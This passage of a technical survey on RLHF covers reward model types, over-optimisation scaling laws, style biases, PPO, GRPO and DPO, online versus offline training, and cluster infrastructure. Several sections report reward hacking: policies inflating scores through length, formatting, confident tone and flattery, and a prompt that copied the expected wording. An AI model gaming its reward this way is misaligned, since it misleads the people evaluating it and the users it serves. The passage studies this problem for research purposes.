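Several newer kinds of grader do more than output a number. The published scores on RewardBench 2 don't show a steady advance from one kind to the next, though the models also differ in size, age and training data:

| Kind of grader | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.1 |
| Critique, then score | DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 64.4 |
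| Reasoning, then verdict | RM-R1, 32B | 71.0 |
| General model asked to judge | Qwen3.5, 27B | 81.1 |
| Rubric | Auto-Rubric, 32B | 82.3 |
| Rubrics, tools and recorded evidence | Skill-RM, 27B | 85.0 |

A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a verdict. It can work through a calculation before judging which answer is correct, and a developer can read the reasoning. Generating this text for every judgement takes more computation than a scalar model's single pass over the answer.

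The extra reasoning may not produce a better training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges of short stories to reason before answering and others to answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when each judge labelled new pairs from a policy during training, the immediate judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, as rated by the same reference judge. At the peak, policies trained with immediate judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two contests in three. By the end, policies trained with reasoning judges had also lost 130 points of their gains, compared with 60 for the others.

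This result needs some caution because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, and the reference judge was itself an immediate one, so it may have favored policies trained by its own kind. A different judge compared 80 pairs of the policies' best stories and chose the story from the immediate judge's policy 42 times, close to chance. The benefit of a larger judge looks better supported. Among the immediate judges, one with 14 billion parameters gave the best results when training a four-billion-parameter policy, so it can help to make the judge larger than the model it trains.

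Rubric graders help most when answer quality has many parts, and they let a developer see which part an answer failed. However, someone has to write the rubric, and results also depend on how the judge uses it. In *Skill-RM*, the judge chooses relevant rubrics, reference material and tools and records evidence for each criterion, and a fixed rule then determines the verdict. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 81.1 to 85.0, while pasting the general resources into the prompt lowered it to 77.7.

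Policy discriminators start from a different question: do these two answers come from the same model? Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, generated answers from a large pool of language models. For each prompt they took two answers from one model, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and one from another, $B$, and trained the reward model to give the matching pair the higher score:

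$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\big(r(x,A_1,A_2)-r(x,A_1,B)\big)$$

This needs no human labels, so the developer can generate as large a training set as its budget allows. The model is then trained on a smaller set of human rankings to learn which differences people care about. During reinforcement learning, this reward model compares each new answer with a reference answer and gives higher rewards to more similar answers. Dou and colleagues report that their seven-billion-parameter version reached 81.0% accuracy on science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for earlier reward models, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. The method requires a good reference answer for every training prompt. The reference also gives the reward model information that an ordinary one lacks, which may account for part of the gain.

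### How optimisation turns against the reward

Each of these graders makes mistakes, and a policy trained against one will drift towards the answers that grader overrates. The answers improve at first, but later the score can keep rising while their quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of labels, because they would have to judge the policy's answers repeatedly during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, from three million to three billion parameters, on 90,000 of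 those pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. They measured how far each had moved from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

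$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ how quickly they erode. Both differ between the two methods and between reward models.

A best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $a-2bd$, is zero. This happens at $d=a/(2b)$, where the gain is $a^2/(4b)$. With the invented values $a=0.8$ and $b=0.16$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, and the gain is 1.0, or one standard deviation of the gold scores. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain is already 0.79 with 16 answers, and by 60,000 it has fallen from the peak to 0.93. Most of the benefit comes early, and the decline after the peak is easy to miss because it is gentle at first.

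For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, with a height of $b$ times that distance. Gao and colleagues found that $a$ was nearly constant across reward model sizes in this case, while $b$ fell steadily as the reward model grew. So a larger reward model mostly lets the policy move further from its starting point before the true reward begins to fall.

More data also helped, though no simple formula was found for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement over one, but a single pass over 8,000 did. The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference. A six-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

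Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$ before running the experiment up to 60,000, where the curve still predicted the results well. However, KL distances aren't comparable between best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

### Why the curve bends down

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality by itself. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for high scores then raises quality and noise equally, so half of every gain in score is real. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never declines. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must grow as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on.

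Length is the standard example. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Reinforcement learning then keeps making answers longer past the point where more words help. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

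One of their sample questions, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the best-of-$n$ version. Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among a hundred, the proxy's top answer was a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is also only a reward model, and a person would presumably have preferred the sponge.

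### What later studies added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem, because the policy still learns from a limited set of preferences and can over-optimize for them.

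Gao and colleagues had left the effect of data without a formula, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their theory, an answer's quality is a draw from a normal distribution, and preference data help the policy choose among the draws. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the expected best of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The possible gain is therefore at most

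$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the spread of quality, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with $p=1$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only about a quarter when data are the limit. The formula also suggests how far to optimise: $K$ should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

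Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data can't really distinguish the two, but they do rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or its square root. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. All of these tests selected or reweighted existing answers, and none trained a policy. The theory also assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance, so it may understate what well-chosen fresh labels can do.

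Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked sooner when trained with a reasoning judge, at around step 130 for eight billion parameters and step 320 for four billion. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters, although training steps and KL divergence are different measures. A flawed reward also does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm. Depending on where the errors lie, quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

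### Length, formatting and tone

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench as a check for whether a reward model misses subtle errors or favors polished presentation, two weaknesses that the original RewardBench rarely exposes. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the better-presented answer is the wrong one.

Some well-regarded reward models did worse than chance when presentation favoured the wrong answer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the scores of an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, which got 88.9% when presentation favoured the right answer and 42.1% when it favoured the wrong one. A policy training against that model could often get a higher reward by improving its formatting than by correcting its facts.

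A confident tone can mislead in the same way. If labellers tend to choose confident answers without checking them, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly whether or not the answer is right. Flattery, which has appeared in deployed models, is a related problem.

In one of the story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the outputs from the policy's highest-rated point began with the same line. The reference judge could not penalise the repetition because it rated each story separately against others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an exploit that arose from optimising a prompt for finding defects, without changing the model's weights. One revision of the prompt copied the vocabulary of the expected explanations, which raised a measure of how well the model's explanations matched them from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of defect detection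 did not improve.

### Remedies

Better preference data seem to help most against known style biases. An earlier eight-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 scored 49.3% on the hard part of RM-Bench. The V2 model of the same size and base, trained on the much larger curated collection, scored 86.5%, and a further variant scored 93.5%. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen version in the same family scored only 70.1%, so the data don't explain the whole improvement. A high score also shows resistance only to the kinds of stylistic polish that the benchmark includes.

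Length control is more disappointing. It penalises length in the training objective so that an answer can't win simply by being longer, but the model can still exploit other shortcuts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that length control changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and might have made it worse.

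An ensemble of reward models is meant to catch shortcuts that nobody has identified. The developer trains several reward models, and the policy gets the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer that one model scores too highly then earns little unless the others make the same mistake. In experiments, adding ensembles to the synthetic gold-model design reduced over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. However, an ensemble can't detect a bias that all its models learned from the same labels, and it multiplies the compute needed for scoring.

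Gao and colleagues also worked out what their curve implies for fresh labels, such as Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2. Split a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages with a new reward model for each, and every stage contributes $(d/k)(a-b\ln(d/k))$. Added together, the stages give

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k)$$

which is $b\,d\ln k$ more than a single stage. Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that distances simply add up, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work on repeated rounds that points the same way: retraining slows over-optimisation, and each round brings less than the one before.

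When a program can check part of an answer, the developer can remove that part from the learned reward. Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, are an obvious candidate. Malik and colleagues used short programs to decide which answers followed such instructions, a task on which even the best reward model made many mistakes. Checks can also help a judge model if they fit the question. In the *Skill-RM* experiments, adding question-specific material, such as reference answers and the results of automatic checks, raised accuracy on a test of factual and logical correctness from 82.1% to 89.7%. Giving the plain judge a general Python tool instead lowered its score slightly, from 80.8% to 79.5%. The learned reward still has to cover everything the programs don't check, including whether an answer that avoids the letter u is any good, and the policy can still exploit it there.

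## Training the model against the reward

A reward model can score any answer, but its scores change nothing until a developer uses them to alter the language model. For one prompt $x$, the standard objective, reward minus a KL penalty, is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's answers, is the KL divergence from the reference model. If the policy gives an answer twice the probability that the reference model does, the penalty on that answer is $0.69\beta$. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable, and it also preserves variety, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Without it, the best policy would give the top-scoring answer every time.

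### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in *Lecture 6*. Since $r=\beta\ln e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\big[\ln\pi(y\mid x)-\ln w(y)\big],\qquad w(y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The weight $w(y)$ is the reference probability times a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to 1 over all answers, so we divide them by their sum, $Z(x)$, and call the resulting distribution $q$. The objective becomes

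$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The policy affects only the KL term, which is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi=q$. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the reference model with every answer's probability reweighted by its reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.1. The better answer's reward is 2 points higher. With $\beta=1$, its odds go from 1:9 to $e^2$:9, or 7.4:9, and its probability rises to 0.45. With $\beta=0.5$, its odds are multiplied by $e^4$, or 54.6, and its probability rises to 0.86.

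In the Bradley-Terry model, a 2-point reward gap means that people prefer the better answer by odds of 7.4 to 1. When $\beta=1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by the same 7.4. A smaller $\beta$ makes the multiplier larger than people's preference odds.

### Answers the model almost never gives

Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of one in a billion and a rival answer a probability close to one. Training makes the rare answer as likely as its rival only if its reward is higher by $\beta\ln(10^9)$, or about $21\beta$. At $\beta=1$, people would have to prefer the rare answer by a billion to one, and no realistic preference dataset could support a gap that large.

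The formula doesn't show that this kind of training can only reshuffle what the model already does. At $\beta=0.04$, a value used in several recent setups, the required reward gap is only 0.83, so a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would be enough. The practical obstacle is that the policy has to produce the correct answer before that answer can be rewarded. With eight attempts per visit to the prompt, a one-in-a-billion answer would turn up about once in 125 million visits.

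Training also changes weights that affect every prompt, rather than adjusting each answer separately, and a rare answer may consist of common steps. If thirty steps in a row each have a 50% chance of going right, the whole sequence succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each chance to 90%, it succeeds about 4% of the time. Researchers disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning produces this way, and the formula alone isn't enough to settle the question.

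Many developers also weaken the penalty or drop it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the report on a model for science and mathematics questions, describes training without a KL penalty because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of two H100 chips. This choice is easier to defend there than in RLHF, because a program that checks a number doesn't become less accurate as the answers change. But in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch with a reward only at the end of each attempt got worse over time without a penalty. That penalty measured distance from the recent copy of the policy that had generated the data, so it mainly steadied the updates, and the result is little evidence about whether a model needs to be kept close to its original behaviour.

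### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$, where the language model writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. If scores never tie, a fresh answer from the same model is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so the best of $n$ beats it with probability $n/(n+1)$. That is 80% for four answers and 94% for sixteen, measured by the reward model's scores rather than by human judgments.

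Best-of-$n$ gets these wins with little drift from the original model. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) treats the familiar expression $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ as an upper limit on the KL divergence, which gives at most 0.64 for four answers and 1.84 for sixteen. The true divergence can be much lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example in which it never passes $\ln 2$, however large $n$ is, and the win rate stops at 75%. This happens when a model has two equally likely answers, because even if selection always picks the better one, it ties with the original model half the time. In other examples from the paper, the trade-off between win rate and divergence is close to the best any policy could achieve.

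Best-of-$n$ sampling requires $n$ times as much generation for every question, for as long as the model is in use. Rejection sampling does the extra generation only once, during training. As Lambert describes it, the developer generates several answers to each training prompt, scores them and fine-tunes on the best, with the same next-token loss as SFT. DeepSeek's large SFT round on R1's own best answers worked this way. The method is stable and easy to run, but it discards the low-scoring answers, so the model never learns directly what to avoid.

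### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning uses the bad answers too. We want to know how to change the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise its expected reward. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\ln\pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The sum on the left runs over every possible answer, too many for any computer to go through. The right side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a sample is enough to estimate it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, splits the update into two factors: the direction to change the parameters to make a sampled answer more likely, and a number for how good that answer was.

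Raw rewards work badly as the number that scales each update. If two answers score 7 and 8, both scores are positive, so training pushes both answers up, and which one gains depends heavily on which the policy happened to sample more. Subtracting a baseline of 7.5 turns the scores into −0.5 and +0.5. This doesn't bias the gradient estimate, because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline's contribution averages out to zero. The reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*. The basic algorithm is called REINFORCE, and most later methods differ in how they choose the baseline and limit the size of each step.

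### PPO

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second network. This *value model* looks at an unfinished answer and predicts the final reward. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and a correct answer earns 1. After "The capital is", the value model might predict 0.5. If the next token is "Canberra", the prediction might rise to 0.9, and if it is "Sydney", fall to 0.1. The advantage of a token is any reward received at that point plus the change in the prediction:

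$$A_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

So "Canberra" gets +0.4 and "Sydney" gets −0.4, although the reward model scores only the finished answer. These values are invented. In practice, PPO usually blends estimates over several steps to reduce noise.

Generating answers is slow, so PPO makes several updates with each batch. After the first update, the answers no longer come from quite the same policy, and PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy generated it. For each token, it maximises

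$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

If $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token starts with a probability of 0.30, the objective stops improving once the probability rises to 0.36 when the advantage is positive, or falls to 0.24 when it is negative. The minimum in the formula still allows corrections, so if a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.20, the update raises its probability. These limits are not strict, because updates for other tokens can move a probability past them.

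Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but thousands of small, clipped steps can still take it a long way from where it began. The KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference model over the whole run.

PPO takes a lot of memory and compute because the developer needs the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the value model during training. The value model is usually a large language model that has to be trained alongside the policy. If its predictions are poor, the advantages calculated from them will be poor too.

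### GRPO

In 2024, researchers at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value model. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of the group is the baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s+\delta}$$

Here $m$ is that average, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose four answers score 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their mean is 2, so their differences from the mean are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Dividing these by the standard deviation, 1.22, gives advantages of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, and the second has no effect of its own.

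GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces a weak sentence in the best answer as much as a strong one. PPO can in principle use its value model to distinguish the two. GRPO instead relies on averaging over many answers, so that a phrase appearing equally often in good and bad answers is reinforced in some and discouraged in others.

Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in a learned reward. If the four scores were 2.02, 2.00, 1.99 and 1.99, the advantages would be almost the same as before. The reward model might have no basis for ranking answers with such close scores, yet the policy would learn from the ranking as strongly as from a clear difference in quality. *Aryabhata 2* describes a version that subtracts the mean and skips the division.

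When all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often with right-or-wrong rewards, on problems the policy always or never solves. The setup in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) is typical of current experiments, with eight answers per prompt, clipping, and a KL penalty of 0.04 against the frozen starting model.

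### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues started from the optimal policy above and read the formula backwards. If a reward determines an optimal policy, then a policy also determines the reward for which it would be optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. The reward model's loss then becomes a loss for the policy itself:

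$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big)\big],\qquad h(y)=\beta\,\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The function $h$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are again the preferred and rejected answers. DPO minimises this loss on stored pairs, much as SFT minimises its loss on stored examples. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and weights the update more heavily for pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out that weighting, the model could degenerate.

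The derivation guarantees that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the data cover the possible answers. Real data contain only a few answers per prompt, and the loss does not directly constrain the rest. The loss also depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's. The gap is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If training instead halves the preferred answer's probability and cuts the rejected one's to a tenth, the gap is $\ln 5$, or 1.61, so the loss is lower even though the preferred answer has become less likely. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which may be better or worse than either. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes this drift in a real run with a small Olmo model.

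Still, DPO made preference training much more accessible. Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most open "aligned" models had only been through SFT. Researchers didn't find data and settings that worked well until about that autumn. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then adopted the method.

### What each method needs

| Method | Models needed | Answers used in training | What sets the size of the update |
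|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Policy and reward model, at separate times | The best of the policy's own | Nothing; all the chosen answers count equally |
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward and value models | The policy's own, good and bad | Reward compared with the value model's prediction |
| GRPO | Policy, reference and reward models | Groups of the policy's own | Reward compared with the group average |
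| DPO | Policy and reference model | Stored pairs | How badly the policy ranks the pair |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) advises using PPO only if the budget allows for four to eight times the training cost. Early evidence suggested that the extra spending did not improve results. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and short dialogues, with models of up to six billion parameters.

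Later comparisons favoured PPO, mostly by small margins. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites work by Ivison and colleagues in which PPO improved on DPO by 2.5%, while better preference data brought a gain of 8%. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) puts PPO's average advantage at about 1% when both methods use the same data and about 10% when PPO has a near-perfect reward model, so the value of PPO depends considerably on the quality of the reward. *ProMedical* (2026) compared three methods on a medical test using the same reward signal, and DPO reached 72.05% accuracy, PPO 74.20% and GRPO 76.39%. However, GRPO was the project's own choice and had probably received the most tuning.

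### Fresh answers or stored ones

These comparisons mix two differences. PPO and DPO have different loss functions, but PPO is also an *online* method, which learns from answers the policy writes during training, while standard DPO is *offline* and learns from answers collected beforehand. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated the two differences in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the same loss for online and offline training. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers in a pair instead of always rewarding a wider one. The offline runs used existing pairs, while the online runs sampled new answers from the current policy and used a preference model to label them.

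The preference model had learned from the same pairs, so the online runs had no extra human information. They still did better on all four datasets, by a larger margin on summaries and helpfulness than on harmlessness and general chat. At a given KL divergence from the SFT model they usually won more comparisons, and their peak performance was higher. Tuning can't explain this, because the online runs used one fixed group of settings while the offline results pooled many. However, all the results relied on a "gold" preference model as the judge, and the researchers didn't test the strongest models of the time.

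Tang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Neither the narrower range of the stored answers nor their lower quality explained it convincingly, and larger policies didn't remove it. Offline training made policies better at telling which of two answers was preferred, but worse at writing good ones. Offline training did improve when it used pairs that resembled the starting policy's own answers, as the first stage of an online run would.

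*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) puts more weight on the preference model. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new answers and trains on them, usually adds an explicit preference model that offline DPO lacks. In Zhang's experiments, that model was a key reason for the better results. An offline method that learned from such a model's probabilities performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. The two explanations are compatible, since the online runs in Tang's main comparison had both fresh answers and a model to label them. But Zhang's result suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit without constant sampling.

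### How fresh the answers need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the stages between offline and online training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at Meta and varied how often the copy that generates answers received the latest weights. The copy received them after every update in online training, after every 5, 10 or 100 updates in "semi-online" training, and never in offline training. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems. For chat prompts, an open reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst as a pair.

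| Training | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % wins | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat tests judged by a GPT-4 model, an older one for AlpacaEval than for Arena-Hard. Moving from offline to online training made a large difference on all three tests. Switching from DPO to GRPO did not change the mathematics result beyond the margin of error, and each method scored higher on one of the two chat tests. On mathematics, refreshing the weights only every 100 updates gave 58.9%, as good as fully online training. Training at the same interval was too unstable on chat, where 32 updates already covered the whole set of prompts.

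This is the best evidence here that the source of the answers matters more than the choice between these two losses, although it comes from a single small model. The reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and the online policies learned to write longer answers. The researchers chose which version of each model to test using a length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for length, but other habits that both a reward model and a GPT-4 judge rate highly could still inflate the chat gains.

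All the methods had problems. DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly, and Lanchantin and colleagues reduced these failures by raising a small constant in the optimiser that damps updates when gradients are close to zero. On mathematics, answers could become very short if the reference model stayed fixed while the policy changed. In the online mathematics runs, the policy's choice of next token became much less varied with both DPO and GRPO, and adding a term to preserve variety didn't reliably fix this. Dividing each answer's loss by its length, as the original version does, made GRPO less stable, and using more than eight answers per prompt brought no further gain.

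The team also tried combining the two kinds of reward, using online DPO. Training on chat alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics first and chat second left it at 33.3%, so the chat stage erased the gains from the first. The reverse order gave 54.7%, and mixing both kinds of prompt in every batch gave 57.3%, with chat scores at least as good as those from chat training alone. A developer who runs RLHF last therefore has reason to keep some problems with checkable answers in the training mixture.

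### What recent recipes use

PPO was the default for RLHF in the first year or so after ChatGPT, and DPO dominated open work in 2024. Since R1, GRPO and its variants have become the usual choice for reasoning tasks, where the group average takes little compute and a value model would have to predict the outcome of very long answers. DeepSeek still used GRPO to train the specialists it merged into its V4 models. For tasks that a program couldn't check, it replaced the usual scalar reward model with a generative one that follows rubrics, but kept GRPO.

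Developers still use DPO as a stage before reinforcement learning, as in Olmo 3, because it takes less compute. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, thinks that developers can tune many of these algorithms to suit a given task, and that the training data matter more than the choice of algorithm. The gains of 8% from better data and 2.5% from PPO are consistent with this view, though that comparison predates today's long agentic runs.

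## Running the training loop on a large cluster

Applying GRPO to a frontier model requires several separate programs and thousands of chips, even though the algorithm's update rule fits in a line or two. Lambert calls reinforcement learning at the frontier "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem".

### One training step

Microsoft AI's (2026) report on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, is one of the fuller public accounts of such a system. A controller picks a prompt from the training set and passes it to a "problem worker", which requests a group of rollouts. For each rollout, a "rollout worker" sends the prompt to an inference engine, a program built to generate text quickly. If the model calls a tool, the rollout worker runs the command in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole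 conversation back to the engine. This continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or time.

Scoring comes next. A rollout worker can grade a mathematics answer on its own. If a judge has to compare several answers, the problem worker does the grading, because it has the whole group. The problem worker then computes the advantages, and the controller gathers finished groups into a batch for the trainer. The trainer runs on its own chips with its own software. It computes the gradients, updates the weights and sends the new weights to the inference engine, which uses them to generate the next answers.

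That last transfer is harder than copying a file because the trainer and the engine divide the weights among their chips differently, and a trillion-parameter model's weights take up 2 TB at 2 bytes per parameter. At the start of a job, Microsoft AI's system works out where each slice of each weight matrix has to go, and it reuses that plan for every transfer.

Most of the chips generate text. In Microsoft AI's largest job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips ran inference and the other 768 did the training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, gives a similar split, with up to 8,576 chips for inference and 1,920 for training. Some of the generated text can't be used for training, because GRPO ignores a group whose answers all get the same reward. To limit this waste, Microsoft AI first samples 16 answers to each problem and continues to the full group of 128 only if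 between 5% and 80% of those 16 pass.

### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer uses PPO to train a 70-billion-parameter policy, with value, reward and reference models of the same size. A common setup needs 16 bytes for each parameter being trained: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A frozen model needs only 2 bytes per parameter, for the weight.

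| Model | Bytes per parameter | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 1.12 TB | 1.12 TB |
| Value model | 16 | 1.12 TB | – |
| Reference model | 2 | 0.14 TB | 0.14 TB |
| Reward model | 2 | 0.14 TB | 0.14 TB |
| Total | | 2.52 TB | 1.40 TB |

GRPO does without the value model, which reduces the memory needed to hold these numbers by 44%. On chips with 80 GB of memory, that means at least 18 chips instead of 32. If a developer also drops the KL penalty and checks answers with a program, only the policy's 1.12 TB remains.

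The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the trainer keeps while it computes gradients. It also leaves out the inference engine, which needs its own copy of the policy and a cache of values for every token in the conversation so far. In a model with the layout of Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, or 42 GB for a rollout of 128,000 tokens. Thirty such rollouts at once would fill 1.3 TB, more than the policy's training state. Microsoft AI names this cache as the main bottleneck when its model writes long answers in a single turn. So the value model took up a large share of memory when answers were short, but it takes up a smaller share in runs with very long rollouts.

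### Why generation takes so long

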